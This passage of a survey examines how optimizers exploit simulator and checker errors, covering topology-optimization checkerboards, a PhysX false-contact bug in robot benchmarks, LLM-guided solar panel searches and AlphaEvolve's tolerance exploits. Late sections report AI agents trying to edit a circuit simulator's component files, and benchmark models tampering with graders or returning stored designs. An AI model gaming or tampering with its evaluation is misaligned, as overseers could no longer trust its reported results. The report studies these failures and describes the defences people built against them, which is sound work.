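The network of elements is called a mesh, and refining it does for space what a shorter time step does for time. To test a checkerboard, an engineer can keep the design fixed and divide each of its squares into smaller elements. For the same load as before, the computed stiffness falls quickly:

| Four-node elements per checkerboard square | Stiffness compared with solid material |
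|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 17% |

Smaller elements allow the material near the corner to deform more than the rest of the square. Each halving of the element size lets the joints stretch by roughly the same additional amount, so the stiffness keeps falling slowly towards zero. The result never converges, which is also a sign that something is wrong with the design.

Testing a design on a finer mesh works only if the design stays the same. If the program optimizes again on that mesh, it can produce a finer checkerboard with one element per square, and the score will be as wrong as before. In *HoneyTop90* (2022), unfiltered square elements produced checkerboards in a standard test beam on both a 90 × 30 and a 180 × 60 mesh.

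Rerunning the optimization with a finer mesh can also change the design for a legitimate reason. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam that gained many thin bars when the mesh went from 600 elements to 5,400. Finer structures are often stiffer, and a finer mesh lets the program find more of them. The original problem sets no limit on how fine the structure may be, so this is closer to a misspecified objective than to a numerical artifact. An engineer can't tell whether the analysis is wrong just from seeing the design change with the mesh.

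### What the remedies cost

Higher-order elements have extra nodes, usually along their edges, so the edges can curve. According to Sigmund and Petersson, elements with eight or nine nodes prevent checkerboards only when $p$ is small enough. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples the limit was 2.29, well below the usual 3. These elements also take much more computing time.

Better elements may still overestimate stiffness if the design also becomes finer. Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018), in *QR-patterns*, studied a method that saves time by dividing each large element into many small density cells. They optimized a beam with 16 cells per element and a more flexible displacement formula than the four-node one. The result contained disconnected patches of material, yet the analysis rated the beam almost three million times stiffer than a finer mesh did. In tests on single elements, the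 overestimate reached a factor of $10^8$.

These patterns form inside the elements. When a real part is pulled apart at a gap, the displacement jumps across the gap, but the formula inside an element is smooth, so the simulated element carries force across it. Even terms up to the twelfth power were not accurate enough for a gap one tenth as wide as the element. *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi‐resolution topology optimization* presents a later method that uses more complicated formulas only where checks find analysis errors, half-dense material or the patterns themselves.

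Most programs use a filter instead. A sensitivity filter replaces each element's gradient with a weighted average over its neighbours within a chosen radius, so adjacent elements get similar gradients and an alternating pattern can't easily grow. Sigmund and Petersson recommend it as simple and fast, but call it "purely heuristic" because nobody had proved that it leads to a well-defined problem. The filter also changes what the program optimizes. For stiffness problems, topoptlab's *Introduction to Topology Optimization* notes that the filtered gradient belongs to a different model of elasticity, in which each point also responds to material some distance away.

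A density filter averages the densities and keeps the original objective, but it leaves blurred edges of half-dense material. In Sigmund's beam, these edges raised the compliance to 76.88. The compliance fell to 64.18 when he converted every element to solid or empty.

The filter radius also sets a minimum feature size, since the design can't vary much over shorter distances. This helps the analysis because, as Sigmund notes, modeling even basic bending requires at least a couple of elements across a bar's width. But a minimum size also excludes good designs. On a fine mesh, Sigmund obtained a beam about 3% stiffer by using a smaller filter that allowed thin bars. The search took 779 iterations instead of 42, partly because he raised $p$ gradually.

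In the method that Gupta and colleagues studied, too small a filter can worsen the problem, because it may narrow a gap without closing it, and narrow gaps are harder to analyse. In their beam, a filter radius of 2.6 density cells removed the false stiffness, and the computed compliance came within 2% of the value from the finer mesh.

Other remedies limit the design directly. Limiting how quickly density can change from one element to the next provably makes checkerboards fade as the mesh gets finer, but Sigmund and Petersson considered this too slow for practical work. Limiting the total length of the design's edges needs less computation, but finding the right value takes trial and error. A mesh of hexagonal elements can also help, because two that touch always share a whole edge, not just a corner. *HoneyTop90* reports no checkerboards with them, even without a filter.

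*Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) proves that, with suitable restrictions on the design, checkerboards cannot persist as the element size approaches zero. No comparable proof is available for the exploits in Sims's creatures or in hide-and-seek. The proof does not guarantee that a particular coarse mesh is accurate, so an engineer still has to refine the mesh and check the result.

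### Noticing the pattern

A checkerboard is easy to see if someone looks at the design. SIMULIA's manual page *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, for a commercial optimization program, shows one and warns that it "is not a valid design". But Sigmund and Petersson warn that many commercial programs automatically smooth the final picture. This hides the pattern without correcting the calculated stiffness, so an engineer may end up with a neat drawing and not notice that the stiffness value is wrong.

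Checkerboards can't be detected from the numbers alone. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026), language models set up and ran optimizations. In one case, the filter radius they chose was too small and the result was a checkerboard. The program converged normally and its text log showed nothing wrong, but another model identified the pattern in an image of the result and recommended a larger radius.

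Park and Chung suggest that this check works because checkerboards are well documented in the text that language models learn from, so it may miss less familiar artifacts. The image also doesn't always show a checkerboard. In free material optimization, the program chooses each element's stiffness in several directions instead of a single density. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) notes that a checkerboard in those values may disappear when the program draws the result.

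## A false contact in PhysX and its effect on robot benchmark scores

Unlike the checkerboard error, which made bad structures score well, a contact error in Nvidia's PhysX engine mostly lowered the scores of simulated robots. A robot would put an object where it belonged, the engine would throw the object out, and the benchmark would record a failure. The robots did not exploit the error. The case matters because *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, which Alex Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in October 2026, counts how often an artifact decides a score, a count missing from most accounts of exploits.

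Zhou and colleagues mainly studied RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark in which a simulated two-armed robot performs 50 tasks, such as stacking bowls or opening a microwave. The policy they tested most, LingBot-VA, predicts both future video and the robot's actions. In one episode, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can weighed 10 g, so it gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 m. The jump happened between two camera frames, so the cause can't be seen in a video of the can flying away.

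### How the engine found an overlap that wasn't there

For collisions, the simulator represents the can as 22 convex pieces and the basket as 54. PhysX uses GJK, a standard algorithm, to look for the closest points of two pieces. GJK subtracts every point in one piece from every point in the other. The results form a single shape whose distance from the origin equals the distance between the pieces. GJK then searches for the nearest part of that shape using a point, line segment, triangle or tetrahedron, and it exchanges corners until the distance to the origin stops shrinking.

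A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line is degenerate and makes this calculation unreliable, so PhysX drops it and falls back on a line segment. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does this whenever

$$|\mathbf{ab} \times \mathbf{ac}|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

where $\mathbf{ab}$ and $\mathbf{ac}$ are two sides of the triangle in metres. The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the test depends on size as well as shape. It rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², however well formed. The number $2^{-23}$ is the relative precision of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. It makes a poor limit for areas in a scene with small parts, and the piece of basket wall that launched the can measured only 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

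Without the triangle, the algorithm stops early, returns two points that aren't the closest ones, and skips the check on whether the pieces are near enough to touch. PhysX then selects the faces that contain these points. One point lies inside its piece or on the far side, so its selected face points away from the other piece, and PhysX measures the separation from the wrong side. It reports an overlap equal to the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them, so a wider gap produces a deeper false overlap.

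In the task of placing a can in a basket, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm, but in the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces were a median of 15 mm apart. The can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so it can't have sunk 21.5 mm into the wall.

The contact solver then removes the whole overlap in one step, which requires a speed of

$$\frac{21.5\ \text{mm}}{4\ \text{ms}} = 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

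The measured change in the can's velocity was 4.36 m/s. Nothing removes this speed once the overlap is gone, so the can flies out. The same division gives only 6.9 m/s for the can that reached 22 m/s, so something else must have added speed, perhaps several contacts pushing at once.

Shorter time steps would make this problem worse, although they helped with Cheney's soft robots. Removing the same overlap in 2 milliseconds takes twice the speed and gives the can four times the energy. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns of a similar problem with objects that really overlap. They may "explode" because the engine tries to separate them in a single step, and drastically shortening the step of a running simulation can have the same effect.

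### Hard and soft contact

PhysX uses hard contact, which doesn't allow bodies to overlap, so the solver corrects any overlap as fast as its speed limit permits. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which corrects overlaps more slowly. A setting called the time constant controls the speed of the correction, and larger values make contact softer. The default is 20 milliseconds, or five of RoboTwin's time steps.

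To compare the engines, Zhou and colleagues removed the robot and started the can at rest in 300 poses in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 mm. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
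| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

How fast an engine corrects an overlap matters more than which engine is used. With a shorter time constant, MuJoCo also throws many of the cans, though not far. NVIDIA recommends limiting the separation speed, which worked in this test. It also suggests that extra velocity iterations may reduce the injected energy. Exit speed nearly doubled when Zhou and colleagues raised the number of iterations, but they raised two kinds at once, so the result doesn't show the effect of velocity iterations alone.

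Soft contact also limits the damage from a false overlap. In one episode of LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the engine reported that a mug overlapped a microwave's plate by 243 mm, while MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s. In PhysX, a false overlap about a ninth as deep threw the can at 22 m/s.

MuJoCo's developers regard hard and soft contact as different approximations of reality. Soft contact is easier to defend for a rubber fingertip than for a metal can against a rigid wall.

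### Separating the engine's failures from the robot's

Zhou and colleagues built an auditing tool, SimuGuard, which records the position, velocity and contacts of every object at each time step. It looks for an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within about a quarter of a second, either flying free or still colliding violently with its container.

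A bottle dropped into a bin can also meet these conditions. An object that falls a height $\Delta z$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, so SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object moved at more than 1.5 times that speed. In ten episodes of a task with bottles and a bin, this check removed all 20 false alarms. The tool also discards events in which the robot pushed a container and the object inside moved with it.

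An artifact in a failed episode didn't necessarily cause the failure. To test whether it did, SimuGuard first rebuilds the scene and repeats the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduces every recorded number exactly. It can't start the replay in the middle, because PhysX doesn't restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching. SimuGuard then repeats the episode with one setting changed, so that from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it, the engine can push the ejected object out of an overlap at no more than 1 m/s. Everything before the change is identical, so any difference in the outcome must come from the change. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

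Most of the artifacts occurred in five tasks that involve containers with thin walls. LingBot-VA failed in 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact, as did 19 of the successes. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one. The score for the five tasks depends heavily on how one counts the 59 affected episodes:

| Treatment of the 59 episodes | LingBot-VA's success rate |
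|---|---|
| All count as failures | 75.8% |
| As the benchmark scored them | 83.1% |
| Outcome of the rerun with the speed limit | 87.3% |
| Left out | 98.0% |
| All count as successes | 98.5% |

In the reruns, 21 of the 40 failures became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes became failures. In some of those ten, the artifact may have helped the original run succeed, since an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket. But the rerun also repeats commands that the policy chose after the can had flown off, and those commands may not work when the can stays put. So 21 is only a rough estimate of how many failures the engine caused.

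The artifact also affected which scenes the policy was tested on. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration that uses the exact position of every object, and skips any scene where the demonstration fails. In the can task, it skipped 22 scenes. The artifact occurred in 16 of those demonstrations, and 13 of the 16 succeeded with the speed limit.

### Changing one constant

Nvidia had already lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$ in PhysX 5.4.0, so only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm² fail the test. But SAPIEN, the simulator RoboTwin runs on, still included version 5.3.1. Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold in a copy of SAPIEN's library. When they recomputed 20 false contacts with the new value, all of them disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth.

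In new episodes on the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 89 times out of 100 with the original engine and 98 times with the repaired one. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The success scores alone don't rule out chance. In the 83 scenes that both tests shared, the policy succeeded only in the repaired engine 8 times and only in the original twice, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. With the repair, a second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. LingBot-VA's results hardly changed on 39 other tasks, with 721 successes out of 780 before the repair and 719 after.

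Game developers already had a workaround for flying objects. *PhysX Best Practices*, a guide for the open-source game engine O3DE, warns that an object overlapping the terrain might "rocket into space" and suggests switching off the persistent contact manifold, which keeps GJK's last result as a starting point for the next step. Without it, PhysX uses a different contact routine. When Zhou and colleagues switched the manifold off, LingBot-VA had an artifact in 3 of 100 episodes on the container tasks. The advice may therefore work partly because it avoids false contacts, although O3DE recommends it for real overlaps.

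### How far the audit can be trusted

Five robotics engineers watched clips from the can task without knowing where each came from. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of 40 clips that SimuGuard had flagged, and in none of 20 deliberately difficult comparison clips. The tool was much less precise on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where 26% and 30% of the checked flags were real artifacts. However, a reviewer found only one artifact in 200 unflagged episodes.

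Looking only for deep overlaps works worse than SimuGuard. On RoboLab, a rule that flagged the same share of episodes based on their deepest overlap was right 13% of the time and found about a third of the real artifacts, while SimuGuard found 84%.

Removing the real artifacts raised the best policy's score on RoboLab only from 28.1% to 28.5%. An artifact like this mainly penalizes good policies, because a policy that seldom puts an object in the right place has few successes to lose. The two benchmarks that run on MuJoCo had few artifacts, 2 in 400 episodes and 5 in 300, and none involved a speed above 1.6 m/s.

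Zhou and colleagues also compared five models in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The real robot's tasks were stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket.

| Model | Original engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
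| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

After the repair, the rank correlation between the simulator and the real robot, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. The new figure is fragile because LingBot-VLA and HyVLA are only one success apart in both the repaired engine and the real tests. Counting HyVLA's 200 extra episodes would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA in simulation and lower the correlation to about 0.87, still well above 0.40. On RoboDojo, correcting for artifacts did not change the order of the eight models tested, so the repair won't necessarily improve every ranking.

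### What an optimizer could do with the error

Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies and did not adjust the robots' actions to raise a score. Their audit therefore did not test whether an optimizer would exploit the error, but it is fairly safe to infer that one would. The benchmark requires the can to stay in the basket, so a throw lowers the score. If the score were the can's speed or the distance it travelled, the energy added by the error would raise it. A can launched at 22 m/s and 45 degrees would land about 49 m away without air resistance.

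An optimizer would not need much luck to find the error, since LingBot-VA triggered it in 37 of 90 episodes of the can task without being rewarded for it. In exact replays, the same commands in the same scene produced the same throw, so an optimizer training in one fixed scene could repeat its best throw. In varied scenes, it would have to find a way of placing the can that triggers the error reliably, and it is not known whether one exists.

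The smaller threshold would not remove every exploitable error. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two really overlapped, by up to 32 mm. PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the highest speed that a fall in the scene could produce, and the smaller threshold made no difference. *When the Simulator Fails* also reports false contacts in the version of PhysX that runs on graphics processors, where this threshold has no effect.

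*IndustReal* (2023), a paper on training robots for assembly tasks, had already warned that a learning agent can exploit inaccurate collisions, much as the jittering robot ant did. An agent rewarded for placing objects correctly might instead learn to keep them away from thin walls. On a real robot, this caution would be unnecessary and hard to trace to a simulator error.

RoboLab has a fault that could help such an agent more directly. SimuGuard flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with the gripper after it had opened. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 clips and found the object stuck to the open gripper or passing through it in 10 of them. Only 5 of the 179 episodes counted as successes, so the fault added very little to these policies' scores. But training that rewarded a robot for carrying objects could teach it to carry them without closing its gripper.

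## Solar panels designed by a language model against a ray tracer

Zhou and colleagues tested finished robot policies. Researchers at Google instead had a language model search for solar panel designs that would score as high as possible in a faulty simulator.

A flat panel on a roof catches little light when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and a flat panel receives only a third of the light it would get if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed with calculations and experiments that three-dimensional structures can produce several times as much energy as a flat panel from the same area of roof. One of their designs was an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) searched for better designs in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with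 LLM guided Tree Search*. The first designs they found had excellent scores but could not have worked.

### A search through programs

Sims's system changed a creature's genes at random, whereas Brenner and colleagues used Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a language model is given a program and its score and writes a new version that might score higher. The programs form a tree, with each new one branching off the program it modifies. Here, each program produced a list of triangular panels, with nine numbers giving the three corners of each triangle. Changing one line of a program can tilt every panel or add a row of walls.

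This kind of search needs few attempts to find exploits. Two of the searches in the paper tried about 200 programs each, a small fraction of the number of creatures in one of Sims's runs. The first exploit that Brenner and colleagues illustrate was candidate 104.

A second AI system, Google's coding agent Antigravity, prepared the simulator. It started from a copy of the 2012 paper, found the original code online, got it running again and reproduced the results for the flat panel and the cube. It also found several small errors. For example, the code calculated the angle of light entering a second panel before updating the refractive index for that panel.

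### Tracing rays to the sun

The simulator computes the energy from a single day, June 21, 2011, in Boston. It divides each panel into small cells and calculates their power every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, about 150 times in all. Each time, it traces a straight line from the centre of every cell towards the sun. If the line hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. If not, the cell's power is

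$$P = \eta\,T(\theta)\,I\,A\cos\theta$$

where $A$ is the cell's area, $I$ the strength of the sunlight after it has passed through the atmosphere, and $\theta$ the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel. $T$ is the fraction of the light that gets through the panel's cover, about 86% when the sun is directly in front, and $\eta$ is the efficiency of the cell, fixed at 12%. The simulator also follows reflected light to one further panel. The score is the total energy for the day.

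The paper describes a base 20 m wide but gives yields in milliwatt-hours, which by its formulas would fit a base about 3.5 cm wide. The discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between designs, because when light travels in straight lines, the ratios between their yields are the same at any size.

### Panels in mid-air

The first search found designs about four times as good as the flat panel. Some panels in these designs hung in the air without support, so that light could pass underneath and reach other panels.

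The design could include floating panels because the simulator computes light but not gravity, and nobody had added a requirement that panels have supports. A more accurate ray tracer would have given these panels the same advantage, so it was not a numerical artifact. An engineer might be able to build something similar with thin posts, which would cast little shadow.

Antigravity noticed the problem and proposed a test for it. The test starts with the triangles that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any triangle that shares a corner with one already reached. If any triangles are left over, the design gets a large penalty. This rules out floating panels, but it doesn't check whether a structure is strong enough to stand. A heavy panel attached by a single corner would pass, even though that joint would be as weak as the ones in a checkerboard.

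Missing supports probably don't explain the whole gain. A structure inside a cube can't absorb more light than falls on the cube. This limit, which the paper doesn't calculate, is about 2.6 times the flat panel's yield, based on the paper's formula for the strength of sunlight and the sun's path on that day, even if the panels reflect nothing. So either the design that scored four times the flat panel's yield extended beyond a cube on the same base, or the simulator counted some of the light more than once.

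Brenner and colleagues mention both faults. In one exploit, the search placed panels outside the permitted box, out of the other panels' shadows. The ray tracer may have calculated the extra light correctly, but the structures being compared were supposed to occupy the same area of roof. The prompt printed in the paper includes a warning that any coordinate outside the box brings a score of zero. The next exploit relied on the other fault, counting light twice.

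### Slivers and stacked panels

After the connection test was added, the search found high-scoring designs made of slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. According to Brenner and colleagues, the simulator's intersection test failed to register panels separated by such small gaps, so light passed through solid material and several panels collected the same light.

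They don't identify the code responsible. One common cause is that many ray tracers ignore hits closer than some small distance, because rounding errors can make a ray that starts on a panel appear to hit that same panel immediately. A second panel within that distance of the first then casts no shadow on it.

If that was the cause, a simple stack of three flat panels, with gaps too small for the simulator to detect, would have beaten every valid design. In the simulation, each panel would have received full sunlight, for a total of 3,037 milliwatt-hours (mWh). The best valid design with the same panel area produced 2,012 mWh. In reality, the top panel would shade the others, so the stack would produce no more than a single flat panel.

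Narrow slivers can also produce errors because the simulator tests only one point in each cell, its centre. If a sliver's shadow falls between the centres of the cells below, those cells lose no power, while the sliver still collects light of its own. If the slivers were placed at random, the errors would tend to cancel out, because a shadow that covers a centre darkens the whole cell. But a search keeps the arrangements in which most of the shadows miss the centres.

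Like the checkerboard error, this is a numerical artifact, and smaller cells would reduce it. Smaller cells wouldn't help with the stacked panels if a safety margin was the cause, because every ray would still start too close to the next panel. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels instead. They don't describe how the penalties work or say whether they also changed the intersection test.

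### Inspecting the winners

The repairs followed a loop:

1. The language model proposes designs and the simulator scores them.
2. Antigravity and a human expert examine the results for violations of physics.
3. Antigravity rewrites the simulator or adds a constraint to the score.
4. A new search begins.

Cheney's team, the developers of NERO and others had done something similar by hand. The new part is that a coding agent did much of the inspecting and wrote the patches. Each round of inspection and patching therefore takes less human work, although the paper doesn't report how many rounds there were or how much of the inspection the human expert did.

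*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that takes a related approach. When a candidate program passes its evaluation, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper doesn't use suspected exploits as parents for new programs, which stops a program with an inflated score from dominating the search. But the evaluation doesn't change, so later programs can exploit the same fault, whereas a patch like the connection test applies to every later design.

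Both methods depend on the inspector recognizing an exploit. Floating panels and stacks of slivers look wrong in a picture, and a score four times the flat panel's yield is suspicious. An exploit would be much harder to spot in a sensible-looking structure that gained 3% from a few missed shadows.

### The designs that survived

With the patches in place, Brenner and colleagues ran searches with different limits on total panel area, given here as multiples of the base area.

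| Design | Panel area | Energy in one day (mWh) | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted Sawtooth | up to 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 |
| High Table | up to 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Open South Cavity | up to 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | up to 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The High Table has a flat roof on east and west walls, and its north and south sides are open. It uses 40% less material than the cube and produces 88.8% as much energy. The Open South Cavity, which has a dividing wall down the middle, beats the cube by 2.9%.

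The Tilted Waffle could use four times as much panel area as the cavity but produced slightly less. Brenner and colleagues blame the shadows its closely spaced walls cast on one another. The limit of about 2.6 also helps explain this result, because the cavity already reaches about 89% of it and leaves little light for extra panels to collect.

The 2.9% improvement is small enough that a remaining error in the simulator could account for it. Brenner and colleagues don't report testing the cavity with smaller cells or a different ray tracer, though either would be a fairly easy check. An error of a few per cent would matter less for the High Table, which would still be far ahead of the flat panel.

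Other doubts concern physics that the simulator leaves out. It ignores light that doesn't come directly from the sun's part of the sky and assumes that partly shaded cells cause no electrical losses. In real panels, cells are usually wired in series, so one shaded cell can limit the current from the others, and three-dimensional structures shade themselves for much of the day. The score also covers only one day in June. The Waffle's east–west partitions tilt by 19°, which matches the sun's angle from vertical at noon on that day, but at noon in late December the sun in Boston is about 66° from vertical.

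Brenner and colleagues did not build any of the new designs. Even if the simulated yields are right, the structures make sense only where roof space is scarce. The High Table produces twice as much energy as a flat panel but needs up to three times as much panel, and the cavity produces 2.3 times as much energy but needs up to five times as much panel.

### Points that merged and sofas that cut corners

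Language models have found similar faults in programs that check mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve also has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. In most experiments, each program was a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. A single call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of tests.

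In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, writes in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that the first version of the checker treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by placing many of the corners in almost the same spot.

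Some geometry shows why this works so well. Suppose two corners are a tiny distance $\delta$ apart, side by side as seen from a third corner one unit away. Their distances from the third corner are 1 and

$$\sqrt{1+\delta^2} \approx 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

If $\delta$ is 0.00001, the two distances differ by 0.00000000005. A checker that accepts differences of up to a ten-billionth would count them as equal. If the tolerance were smaller, AlphaEvolve would only have to move the corners closer together.

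Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to divide the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Since the difference above also shrinks with the square of $\delta$, squeezing the corners together no longer helped. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner has four.

They took similar care with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's movement as a series of positions. A checker that tested only those positions could have let the sofa cut through a wall between one position and the next, as a fast ball in a simulator can pass through a thin wall between two time steps. Their checker therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside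 the corridor throughout.

Even with this strict scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, it found a sofa with a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. Georgiev and colleagues estimate its true volume at 1.84.

But strict checking can be slow. For another problem, they compared a fast checker that used floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A search can use a fast checker as long as a strict one checks the final result. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for bounds on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. A separate step then recalculated the bound in exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in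 the direction that kept the bound valid.

### When a tolerance does little harm

A loose checker doesn't always produce false results. Several language-model systems have competed to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists a total of 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve, which allowed no overlap, and a later record of 2.635983283 from *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), whose checker ignored overlaps of up to a millionth of the square's side.

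The tolerance can't explain the new record, which was ahead by about 120 millionths. Shrinking every circle's radius by a millionth would remove any overlap that the checker ignored, and would lower the total by only 26 millionths. In practice, shrinking each radius by a hundred-millionth was enough to make the packing exact.

A tolerance that lets circles overlap slightly raises the score only a little, but in the polygon problem a small error in the distances can make a failed attempt look like a solution.

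### Editing the component models

A language model agent with access to files and tools can also try to change the simulator, whereas Sims's creatures could affect the physics only through their own movements. Dharna and colleagues argue that modern models' abilities can make older kinds of failure worse, and access to the simulator's files is one way this could happen.

In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Analog Design Bench Team, 2026), agents design electronic circuits using an open-source simulator, which reads each transistor's behaviour from files supplied with the task. While preparing the benchmark, reviewers found that agents had tried to alter these files' temperature coefficients, which describe how components change as they heat up. This could make some tasks much easier. For example, a voltage reference has to keep its output steady at different temperatures, which is simple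 if the components don't respond to temperature.

The simulator would have correctly computed the behaviour of components that don't exist, so these agents did not exploit a numerical artifact, and better numerical methods would not have helped. The team moved the final test to a separate environment with its own protected component files. Only the finished circuit goes there, so an agent gains nothing by editing its own copy of the files.

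Attempts of this kind seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found that 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to raise the score without doing the intended work. In some, the model wrote a program that was supposed to generate a computer-aided design but returned a stored copy of a public one. Only eight of the 38 earned any reward, and none of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score. Each trial was a separate attempt at a task, whereas ERA and AlphaEvolve build new programs from the ones that score best, so a single successful exploit can shape much of the later search.

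## What the cases share, how they differ, and why more search finds more errors

The circuit-design agents could edit their simulator's files. In most other cases, the optimizer could only propose candidates and compare their scores, yet evolution, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and language models all found exploits. The table lists the main cases and, for comparison, the PhysX error, which no optimizer was exploiting.

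| Case | Optimizer | Faulty part | What the exploit gained | How people noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Evolution | Euler integrator | Unrealistic speed | Not reported | Adaptive integrator |
| Self-striking jumpers | Evolution | Collision code | Height | Not reported | Bug fix, no details |
| Vibrating soft robots | Evolution | Time-step rule, floor contact | Energy from landings | Not reported | More damping, larger bodies, new step rule |
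| Aircraft brake | Genetic programming | Force calculation | Almost perfect scores | Scores too good for a hard task | Corrected simulator |
| Carbon cluster | Evolution | Energy formula | Very low energy | All atoms at one point | Ban on overlap, then a new exploit |
| NERO wall climbers | Evolution | Game engine bug | A way over obstacles | Robots on the walls | Closed loophole |
| Vanishing ramps | Reinforcement learning | Contact physics | Ramps out of seekers' reach | Watching games | No details |
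| Flying humanoid | Reinforcement learning | Unknown | Flight | Watching the robot | Suggestions only |
| Jittering ant robot | Reinforcement learning | Contact settings, motor model | Forward motion | Real robot didn't advance | Retuned contacts, slower motors |
| Checkerboards | Gradient method | Four-node elements | False stiffness | Visible pattern, finer mesh | Filters, other elements |
| Disconnected beam | Gradient method | Formula inside large elements | Stiffness almost 3 million times too high | Finer mesh | Larger filter radius |
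| Floating solar panels | Language model | No rule requiring supports | About 4 times a flat panel's yield | Inspection | Connection test |
| Slivers and stacked panels | Language model | Ray intersection test | Same light collected repeatedly | Inspection | Overlap penalties |
| Objects thrown by PhysX | None | Contact detection | Mostly lower scores | Record of every time step | Smaller threshold |

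Contact between bodies causes more of these errors than anything else. It clearly played a part in five of the 14 cases (the jumpers, the soft robots, the ramps, the ant and PhysX) and may also explain the wall climbers and the flying humanoid. Many exploits produced more of some quantity than physics allows. The swimmers gained energy that their muscles hadn't supplied, the stacked panels collected more light than fell on them, and the checkerboard was stiffer than any real structure with the same amount of material.

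### Absurd pictures and suspicious numbers

The error is obvious when a robot walks up a wall or all the atoms in a cluster share one point. The checkerboards, the jittering ant and the vibrating soft robots looked more plausible.

Feldt noticed the aircraft brake exploit from its scores alone, and the disconnected beam's false stiffness showed only under a finer mesh.

The table includes only exploits that someone noticed, so it probably overrepresents absurd ones and underrepresents those that raised an ordinary-looking design's score by only a few per cent.

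### Choosing the highest score

A candidate's simulated score can be written as

$$S = V + X$$

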